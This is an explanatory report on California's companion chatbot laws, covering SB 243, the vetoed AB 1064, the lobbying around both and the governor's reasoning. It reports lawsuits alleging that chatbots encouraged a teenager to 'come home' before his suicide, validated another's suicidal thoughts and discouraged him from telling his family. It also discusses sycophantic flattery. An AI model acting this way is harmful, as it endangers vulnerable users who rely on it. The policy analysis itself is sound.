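# Gavin Newsom's 2025 decisions on AI companion chatbots: signing SB 243 and vetoing AB 1064

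## What did the two bills say?

On 13 October 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, acted on two bills about companion chatbots, AI systems that converse in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship with a user. He signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to follow a set procedure when users bring up suicide. He vetoed Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064), the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Pluribus News, in *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*, called the outcome a "split verdict". Both legislators are Democrats. Newsom could have signed both bills, since they proposed separate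 chapters in the same division of the state's Business and Professions Code.

### Companion chatbots and the cases behind the bills

Replika, Character.AI and Nomi openly sell companionship. They offer personas that act as a friend, romantic partner, mentor or therapist, and users can usually shape the persona's looks and personality. It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is also a companion chatbot, and two California Assembly committees gave different descriptions within about two weeks of each other when analysing a later bill, SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2026), in *SB 1119*, described companion chatbots as systems that companies market specifically for emotional support and simulated relationships, which leaves ChatGPT out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in its own analysis, also titled *SB 1119*, wrote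 that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots too, since many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user.

Two deaths did the most to bring the issue to legislators' attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot he had named after a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. According to a press release from Senator Padilla's office, she alleges that the company used addictive design features and inappropriate content to lure her son, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he ended his life. Garcia testified for SB 243 at several hearings. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. The lawsuit over his death, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges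 that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and helped him plan his death.

Raine's case extended the problem beyond products built for role-play with characters, like the one Setzer had used, to ChatGPT, which millions of people use for homework or office work. Other families have also sued. The privacy committee's list includes the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023 after months of exchanges with Character.AI chatbots. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive a notice when the system detected acute distress. Character.AI announced at the end of October, two weeks after Newsom's decisions, that it would bar users under 18. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against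 OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Character.AI declared bankruptcy the same month, which Harrison Dupré (2026) discussed alongside the lawsuits and the company's trouble earning revenue in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Legislators also had survey data on teenagers' use of AI companions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported a nationally representative survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the research organisation NORC ran in April and May 2025 for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. In the survey, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so at least a few times a month. A third used them for social interaction or relationships, including 12% for emotional or mental health support, 9% as a friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious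 exchanges. Among the 758 teenagers who had used companions, a third had discussed a serious matter with one instead of with a person.

The 72% includes teenagers who used ChatGPT or Claude as companions, because the definition that respondents read covered such use as well as naming Character.AI and Replika. It therefore doesn't measure how many teenagers had signed up for a companionship app. It also doesn't show that most teenagers had a relationship with a machine, since 46% of all respondents regarded AI companions as a tool or program, and 80% of users spent more time with their friends than with a chatbot. Common Sense Media was also an interested party. It sponsored AB 1064, and its announcement of the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), ended by backing legislation to ban these products for minors. The privacy committee later used a lower estimate from Minnesota's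 attorney general that roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots, with 11% using them daily. Either figure means millions of users nationally.

### SB 243: disclosures and a protocol

The statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The term covers an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses", and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Three kinds of product fall outside:

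- bots that serve only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis of source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- bots inside video games, if they reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce output likely to stir the user's emotions.

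The word "only" narrows the first exclusion, because a chatbot that helps with both spreadsheets and heartbreak does not serve only for productivity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) nonetheless warned of continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products. The broad reading seems to fit the wording better, because the wording concerns what a chatbot can do and does not mention marketing or the maker's purpose.

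Under SB 243, anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California is an operator and owes some duties to every user. The operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Levi, McTigue and Slawe (2025) pointed out in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and they advised companies to give the notice anyway. Wherever users access the platform, the operator must also warn them that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

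The most important requirement is that an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. These requirements apply whatever the user's age, and whether or not the operator knows it. Garcia said after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child or vulnerable person about suicide, but the law does not guarantee this. It requires a protocol aimed at prevention, and a chatbot could still produce such content even if its operator maintains and publishes one.

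The Future of Privacy Forum noted that, to recognise users in danger, operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health, in tension with privacy law. The statute requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but defines neither term.

Further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must then:

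- tell the user that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be fooled;
- by default, remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor outright to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The sexual-content duty covers only visual material and direct urging, so a written erotic role-play with a user known to be 14 could fall outside it. Adam's Law, the broader statute that Newsom signed in September 2026, replaces this group of duties with its own, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

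From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report gives the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year, and its protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for keeping the chatbot from discussing it. The reports contain no personal information about users, and the office will post the data online. The referral counts don't measure how often an operator's system missed a user who needed a referral.

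SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. It names no public enforcer and sets no civil penalty, but a person who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum matters because psychological harm is hard to value in dollars. A user who proved an injury and ten violations could recover $10,000 even if the measurable loss was only a few hundred dollars. The statute does not specify what counts as one violation, such as whether each missed reminder counts separately.

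SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, except that annual reporting starts in July 2027. Levi and colleagues wrote of requirements "phased in by July 1, 2027", which a reader could take as the date of the whole law. That date appears once in the statute, in the section on annual reports. The other sections carry no date, and California laws without one generally take effect on 1 January of the year after signing. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, another law firm's note, confirms both dates.

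### AB 1064: a condition on offering the product

SB 243 lets a company offer a companion chatbot to anyone, as long as it gives the notices and maintains the protocol. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1064, would have let a company offer one to a child, meaning any Californian under 18, only if the chatbot itself was safe.

The final text, archived as AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), opens with findings that cite both lawsuits. They keep the word "allegedly" for what happened to Setzer and Raine. They also state as fact that companion chatbots had already caused documented harms to children, and that these harms were "the direct result of design choices". The definition follows. A companion chatbot is a generative AI system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of these things:

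- retaining information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement;
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

AB 1064's definition excluded chatbots with only two of the three features. It also excluded systems that a business used solely for customer service or internal purposes, and those that their makers designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Tosney's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the Assembly's analysis of the bill after its rejection, traced the definition to a New York law and stated that it included general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships, among them the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used. On paper, AB 1064 still applied to fewer products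 than SB 243, because it covered only systems that showed three specific behaviours, while SB 243 covers systems *capable* of meeting social needs. AB 1064 also demanded much more of the products it covered.

An operator could make such a chatbot available to a child only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct:

1. urging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating;
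2. offering the child mental health therapy without a licensed or credentialed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult;
3. encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity, including the creation of child sexual abuse material;
4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
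5. putting agreement with what the user believes or wants ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimising engagement in a way that overrides the guardrails in the first five items.

Much of this closely follows the allegations in the two lawsuits. The fifth item concerns what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It is the hardest to define because it requires judging accuracy and safety in every kind of conversation. For every item, the test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, so an operator could break the law by offering one that might encourage disordered eating, even if it had never done so with any child. The dispute over the veto came to centre on whether any general-purpose chatbot could have met that standard.

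AB 1064 handled age in two stages. Before 1 January 2027, a user would count as a child only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was one. From that date, a user would count as a child unless the operator had "reasonably determined" otherwise. The first rule would have given operators a reason to avoid finding out whether users were children, which the second would have removed. The bill did not prescribe a method of age assurance, meaning a way to establish whether a user is a child. Tosney noted that the two-stage rule mirrored a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds.

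Under AB 1064, the state's attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, a court order and legal fees, without having to show that a child had been harmed. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf, could have sued for actual and punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The bill set no minimum award for private plaintiffs.

| | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
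| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots covered | Capable of meeting social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Must show all three features: memory, unprompted emotional questions, ongoing personal dialogue |
| Users protected | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors | Children under 18 only |
| Central duty | Give notices and maintain a self-harm protocol | Do not offer children a chatbot foreseeably capable of six kinds of conduct |
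| Age test | Operator knows that the user is a minor | Actual knowledge until 2027, then a reasonable determination that the user is not a child |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct urging, for known minors | No foreseeable capability for erotic or explicit interactions with a child |
| Annual reports | From 1 July 2027 | None |
| Public enforcement | None specified | Attorney general, $25,000 per violation |
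| Private suits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual and punitive damages for a child who suffers actual harm |

### One teenager under both texts

A 15-year-old in California might use a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork and begin to confide in it. This chatbot remembers earlier talks, uses those memories to keep the conversation going, and asks unprompted how the teenager has been feeling since the last one. It meets AB 1064's definition because it has all three required features and the company does not market it solely for research or efficiency. It very probably meets SB 243's too, though its operator could argue that the law was aimed at dedicated companionship apps. Without the unprompted questions about feelings, the chatbot would no longer meet AB 1064's definition but would most likely still meet SB 243's.

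If the operator knows the teenager's age, for example from a birth date on the account, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, send the break reminders and take the measures on sexual content. If the teenager expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must follow its protocol and refer them to a crisis service. But a teenager who talks for forty minutes every night may never see a three-hour reminder, and SB 243 does not stop the chatbot from flattering the teenager or suggesting that their parents would not understand.

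Under AB 1064, that last suggestion would be evidence of prohibited conduct because it discourages a child from turning to an appropriate adult. The operator might already have been in breach before that exchange, because it knew the user's age and could not offer the teenager the chatbot at all if any of the six kinds of prohibited conduct was foreseeable. The attorney general could sue on that basis alone, but the parents would have to show actual harm to their child.

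If the operator does not know that a user is a minor, SB 243's extra duties fall away, but the self-harm protocol still applies, as do the general warning about minors and, if the chatbot could pass for a person, the notice that it is artificial. The law is harder to apply when a teenager has mentioned tenth-grade homework and a learner's permit but never an age, because SB 243 does not define "knows". The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the meaning may depend on what information the operator collects, and on how the law interacts with AB 1043, a separate 2025 California law on age assurance. Padilla tried to change the test in 2026. According to LegiList's *SB 300* (2026), his follow-up bill would have applied the duties on constructive knowledge, which generally means that an operator answers for what it should have known, and would have extended the sexual-content duty to any sexually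 explicit material. The bill stalled when it went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

AB 1064 would not have protected the same unidentified teenager in 2026. An operator without actual knowledge that the user was a child could have treated the user as an adult, and the bill contained no crisis protocol, so SB 243 is the more protective text for that year. From 1 January 2027, AB 1064 would have been more protective. An operator that had never tried to establish the user's age would have had to treat the teenager as a child and avoid all the conduct the bill barred. An operator that had run a reasonable age check and wrongly concluded that the user was an adult would still have had a defence.

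## How did advocates and technology companies shape the bills?

Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 on 20 February. Both legislators gave up much of their bills' original text before the final votes in September. The main trade associations opposed AB 1064 to the end despite Bauer-Kahan's concessions. Padilla's concessions led some of them to accept SB 243, but also led several children's groups to withdraw their support.

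### AB 1064: from a new regulator to a rule about chatbots

AB 1064 began as a plan for a new regulator. *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 22 April, describes a scheme modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each have appointed three members of a standards board. The board would have had until 1 January 2028 to write regulations sorting AI products that children were likely to use into four levels of risk.

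The top level, "prohibited risk", included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt to give a child therapy, manipulate the child into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful emotional attachment. It also covered systems that gave children social scores, assessed their emotions outside medical settings, or scraped pictures of their faces without a parent's consent. Software that graded pupils or targeted advertisements at children would have counted as high-risk, requiring its developers to assess its effects before and after release. Developers would also have had to register their products, label them, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The committee's staff noted a large exception for prohibited products that were necessary for a child's health or safety. These would have moved down to high-risk, so the staff thought the bill did not truly ban any AI product.

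Trade associations opposed this version from the start. A coalition including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected that parents could sue over "harm" that the bill did not define. The coalition wrote that one parent might consider Ayn Rand's books harmful while another might think the same of Karl Marx's. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, objected to giving nine unelected people so much power over AI policy.

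On 23 May, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that removed the board, the audits, the risk assessments and the labels. The documented reason is mainly money. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, attributed the cuts to "budget and other concerns" in its fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, but did not specify the other concerns. According to the fact sheet, the bill's projected cost fell from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands.

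The May text of AB 1064 was shorter than the April text but stricter in one respect. It directly prohibited developers from making a covered product intended for children, whereas the April text had left a board to weigh risks against benefits. The Assembly passed the bill 59–12 on 2 June.

Later cuts were more direct responses to the industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), written for a 15 July hearing, records two concessions to the CCIA-led coalition. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the sections that required consent before companies trained AI on children's personal information, after the coalition argued that training datasets were too large to review item by item. She also limited the rule on scraping faces to cases where the developer knew that the face was a child's. In an 18 August letter, CCIA (2025) and its allies thanked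 her for amendments that "generally improve" the bill but said they still opposed it.

Two rounds of amendments then changed what counted as a companion chatbot. In April, AB 1064's definition had closely resembled SB 243's. The 29 August version added the condition that the chatbot maintain a persona that offered friendship, romance or sex, or that claimed to provide therapy, according to the analysis *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). A general-purpose chatbot without such a persona would probably have fallen outside the bill.

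A week later, the floor amendments of 5 September removed that condition and substituted the three-behaviour definition used in the final text, according to the next analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). They also narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and removed the protections for whistleblowers and the remaining limit on training with children's data. The amendments dropped emotional attachment from the list of harms, although it was central to the accounts of Sewell Setzer's death.

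The last amendments narrowed the bill to one kind of product but probably brought more general-purpose chatbots into that category than the August version had. Tosney, in an analysis for the California Legislature, wrote that the new definition was adopted for uniformity with New York's law. The Raine case may also have contributed, since it became public in late August and the same amendments added findings about it. The change mattered because the industry's main remaining argument was that the bill would shut minors out of general-purpose AI.

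Enforcement changed little: the attorney general's penalty and a harmed child's right to sue were already in the April text.

### SB 243: the amendments of 4 September

Early versions of SB 243 did more than require disclosure. Pluribus News reported that the bill would restrict design methods that encourage engagement, and that Common Sense Media backed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July analysis of AB 1064 described SB 243 as requiring operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users unpredictably, as slot machines do.

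That requirement is not in the law. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) lists two sets of amendments in the Assembly, on 3 July and 4 September, and one of them must have removed it. CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), a press release of 15 September, still described SB 243 as banning addictive reward structures.

The September amendments came six days before the Assembly's vote. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis, lists their main effects:

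- operators no longer had to tell every user that a chatbot was artificial;
- the three-hour reminders applied only to users whom the operator knew to be minors;
- operators' own reports replaced audits by third parties;
- video games and smart speakers gained exemptions.

According to the analysis, these changes also cost the bill some of its support. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that had backed SB 243, called the amended bill "little more than value signaling" in a letter quoted in the analysis. The group complained that chatbots in video games were already interacting with children in troubling ways, that companies could easily ignore a rule that depended on actual knowledge of a user's age, and that the first reports would not arrive until July 2027.

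### How the coalitions changed

The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch (AAP-CA) and Common Sense Media withdrew their support at about the same time, according to letters Lima-Strong (2025) obtained for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. AAP-CA warned that the weakened bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected, and asked lawmakers to restore the audits. Mothers Against Media Addiction, another advocacy group, also stopped supporting the bill.

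A likely reason Common Sense Media and AAP-CA treated the two bills differently is that AB 1064 still made safety a condition of offering the product to children. SB 243 had no such condition, so audits and reminders made up much more of its substance. The loss of audits cannot fully explain the difference, because AB 1064 had lost its own in May and both groups still supported it. The actual-knowledge standard cannot fully explain it either, because AB 1064 also used that standard for the period before 2027.

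CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which had at first opposed both bills, became more favorable to SB 243 as advocates withdrew their support for it. Aodhan Downey, a policy manager at CCIA, told Lima-Strong that SB 243 had ended up as "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. Adam Kovacevich, the Chamber of Progress's chief executive, called it "practical, targeted, and workable" in a newspaper opinion piece that circulated in the legislature before the votes.

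TechNet conceded that SB 243 had clearer rules than AB 1064 but still objected to it. According to the floor analysis, its coalition argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot still covered general-purpose models and that individuals could sue companies over trivial failures, such as a glitch that delayed a reminder. The American Innovators Network, a group of AI startups and entrepreneurs led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It said that smaller companies would struggle to afford speculative lawsuits under SB 243.

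The Senate's 8 September list of registered opponents of AB 1064 contained six associations and no AI companies. The six were CalBroadband, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress, the Civil Justice Association of California, CCIA and TechNet. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chamber of Progress receives money from Google, Apple and Amazon. These ties connect the companies to the campaign, but a TechNet letter is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic in particular wanted, because members did not necessarily share their associations' positions.

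AB 1064 gained many supporters late in the session. The Senate's lists show seven supporting organisations on 29 August and 23 on 8 September. By 22 September, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported nearly 70, including the California Catholic Conference. Both Senate lists show the same six associations opposing the bill.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office would have enforced AB 1064, also backed it. He called the bill a "much needed first step" toward ensuring that companies did not treat children as test subjects. His department estimated that enforcement would cost about $500,000 or less, including a deputy attorney general, a legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants.

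### Advertising and lobbying money

Technology groups' advertising was cheap by the standards of state politics. Lima-Strong found that the American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements about California politics in the three months to late September. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, mostly over its potential effect on classrooms, and dozens of others attacked a different AI bill by Bauer-Kahan. TechNet spent about $10,000 on over a dozen advertisements against AB 1064.

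Far more money went to lobbying, but the published totals cover everything an organisation lobbied on, not just these two bills. Lima-Strong took the figures for associations and advocacy groups from state filings for the first half of 2025. The figures for companies cover the whole year and come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying in California, all subjects |
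| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | All of 2025 | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | All of 2025 | More than $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | More than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | All of 2025 | More than $155,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | January to June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | January to June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | January to June 2025 | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | January to June 2025 | $40,000 |
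| Common Sense Media | January to June 2025 | More than $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | January to June 2025 | $1,500 |

In the first half of 2025, the four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. Meta spent far more in 2025 than in any earlier year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Google spent well under the $10 million it had spent in 2024, when it fought AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism.

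Salem Interactive Media's wire story *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* reported that tech companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against "the measures", citing Tech Oversight California. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, gave the same figure for tech companies' spending on lobbying Sacramento in the first half of 2025, and named the defeat of data centre bills as one of their biggest wins. This widely repeated figure therefore seems to cover lobbying on all subjects.

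The third quarter, from July to September, matters most because both bills took their final form then. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million in Q3* reported that all interests together paid lobbying firms 1% more than in the second quarter, but that total leaves out in-house lobbyists and does not separate technology companies from other clients. The annual figures for Meta, Google and OpenAI do not show what each spent in the third quarter. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reported that Meta's and Google's spending jumped in the second half of 2025 and that both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on. This is better evidence that the companies themselves were involved than their membership of an association, though it does not show what they asked legislators to do.

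Bauer-Kahan said in February 2026 that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight her. The Daily Journal found the figure hard to verify but thought the jump in spending lent her some support. The paper also quoted her as saying that AB 1064 never reached the governor's desk, which is incorrect, since Newsom vetoed it.

In July 2025 Meta also put $20 million into a new political committee for candidates who favour less AI regulation. In August it gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators. Meta told CalMatters that the money was to help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". It also made 34 payments to nonprofits, totalling $1,245,000, at the request of officials including Newsom. A spokesperson for Newsom said such payments do not influence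 the governor's decisions. CalMatters did not link any of this money to either chatbot bill.

### The governor's office and the final votes

Newsom took no public position on either bill before he decided, but his office was involved in SB 243. Two people told Lima-Strong, on condition of anonymity, that Padilla's side had consulted the office on the bill's recent amendments. Padilla said that he had been working "very collaboratively" with the office, and that a bill protects nobody unless the governor signs it. The office declined to comment on the bills. Given these accounts, Padilla was probably writing a bill he expected Newsom to sign, but they do not establish which changes the office wanted or whether it asked for the exemptions.

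Advocates for AB 1064 hoped Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, would help. In August she appeared on a panel with Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California hosted to build support for children's online safety bills. She called regulation "essential" and said that otherwise "we're going to lose more kids". She was speaking about regulation in general, not endorsing AB 1064's text. When Newsom signed SB 243 and other child safety bills in October, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) published a statement from her praising the new laws for protecting children while letting innovation continue.

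Padilla and Bauer-Kahan treated their bills as compatible. Padilla said they could "operate in harmony", and Bauer-Kahan said that everyone deserved some protections but children deserved stronger ones. Bauer-Kahan voted for SB 243 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, and Padilla voted for AB 1064 on the Senate floor.

Both bills passed easily. On 10 September the Senate approved AB 1064 by 31–6 and the Assembly approved SB 243 by 59–1, with 20 members not voting. The next day each bill's original chamber accepted the other chamber's amendments, the Assembly by 60–8 for AB 1064 and the Senate by 33–3 for SB 243. Three Assembly members who had voted against AB 1064 in June voted for it in September. Its majorities in both chambers exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. SB 243 went to Newsom on 22 September, and AB 1064 followed a day later, according to Plural Policy's *Leading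 Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

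## Why did Newsom sign one bill and veto the other?

Newsom acted on both bills on the last day he could. They could have become law without his signature if he had not acted by midnight on Monday 13 October (Wong and Christopher, *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2025).

Newsom's office announced the signing of SB 243 first, in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). The announcement listed 16 new laws on technology and children, including two by Bauer-Kahan on social media warning labels and deepfake pornography. Newsom gave one reason for all of them, writing that chatbots and social media can "inspire, educate, and connect" but without guardrails can also "exploit, mislead, and endanger our kids". He added that California could keep leading in AI if it did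 so responsibly.

The announcement left out AB 1064, which CalMatters took as a hint that Newsom would not sign it. CCIA (2025) was still urging him to veto it that day. He vetoed it a few hours later, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). His office's list for the day, *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025), includes AB 1064 among 49 vetoed bills.

### The veto message

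In his veto message, which Tosney's *Governor's Veto* reprints in full, Newsom supported AB 1064's goal and called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent". He presented SB 243 as his response to what he called "a handful of disturbing instances" of dangerous chatbot conversations. He objected that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He wrote that adolescents had to learn how AI works, how to interact with it safely and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that they could not do so if the state kept the tools from them. He promised to work with the legislature in 2026 on a bill that would "build on the framework established by SB 243".

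Newsom's summary of SB 243 made the law sound stronger than it is. He wrote that, for younger users, operators must "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material". The law requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. His office's announcement earlier that day had at least limited the duty to images. Newsom also left out that the law's special duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor.

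Newsom credited SB 243 with requiring protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" users' suicidal thoughts. That phrase comes from the law's section on annual reports, which operators don't have to file until July 2027. The law's self-harm protocol mainly covers what the chatbot produces.

These differences matter because Newsom relied on SB 243 to show that he had already acted on the problem. SB 243 apparently did not cover all sexually explicit material, since Padilla proposed extending it to do so in SB 300, which his office promoted in *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*.

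### Would AB 1064 have amounted to a ban?

The case for the veto has four steps:

1. AB 1064 let operators offer children only companion chatbots that were not foreseeably capable of the listed conduct.
2. No operator could show this for a general-purpose chatbot.
3. Operators would therefore shut minors out.
4. Minors need to use AI in order to learn to use it well, so shutting them out would harm them.

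Newsom didn't explain why operators would be unable to comply, so the explanation has to come from the industry. The main sources are the CCIA-led coalition's arguments in Tosney's analysis and the coalition's letter of 19 September, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025).

Newsom's veto message for AB 1064 begins with the bill's own term, "companion chatbot", but his objection concerns "conversational AI tools", a much larger group. The coalition argued that the two were nearly the same in practice and that the bill's definition might cover "effectively all chatbots", because most chatbots remember context and most will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. The bill did not define an "emotion-based" question, so even asking whether a user needed anything might count as one. A chatbot that prompted a child to keep a journal about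 their feelings would also qualify.

The journal example is good because therapists often recommend journals. The example of the chatbot checking in is much weaker, because the bill covered only systems that used all three behaviours to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship. Some of the letter's objections also seem to address an older draft. They include objections to the terms "developer" and "intended to be used", which do not appear in the operative provisions of the final text archived by AGORA. Another concerns technical support chatbots, but the final text excluded systems designed and marketed solely for technical assistance.

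The coalition was right, however, that the bill covered some general-purpose products. Tosney's analysis confirmed this, and the bill's findings state that companion features "regularly appear" in chatbots their makers did not intend for companionship.

An operator could have taken such a product outside the bill by removing any one of the three features for minors. The coalition acknowledged this for memory, writing that most chatbots would meet that part of the definition "unless explicitly configured to retain no context". *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that OpenAI had already announced on 2 September that parents would be able to switch off memory on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. If OpenAI had switched off memory for every known minor, ChatGPT would probably have fallen outside AB 1064. Removing the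 emotional questions would have been a less reliable way out, because a language model may still produce one even when its maker has tried to prevent it.

AB 1064's definition did not cover chatbots without memory, which is a strong reply to the claim that the bill was a total ban, but also a weakness in the bill. Such a chatbot could still encourage a child to self-harm, and none of the bill's six prohibitions would have applied to it.

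AB 1064 did not define "foreseeably capable." A strict court might have held that a chatbot was foreseeably capable of a listed output if its operator could predict that it would ever produce one. No general-purpose chatbot could have met that standard, because the same model gives varied replies and some users find ways around its safeguards. A more lenient court might have asked what conduct a reasonable operator would still expect in ordinary use after testing the chatbot and adding safeguards. A well-protected chatbot might then have passed despite a rare failure.

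The wording of AB 1064 favours the strict reading. Legislators required that a chatbot not be foreseeably capable of "any" of the listed conduct. They didn't limit this duty to reasonable measures, the standard they set for sexual content in SB 243. They also said in the bill's findings that safety guardrails become less effective in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. A plaintiff could have quoted this finding against any company that let children chat for hours.

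Legislative staff paraphrased the test differently, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court ruled on which reading was correct. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote that operators could offer children only chatbots that "cannot foreseeably engage" in the conduct, which is close to the strict reading. Tosney described the bill as aimed at chatbots that "foreseeably engage" in it, which sounds more like a test of likely behaviour.

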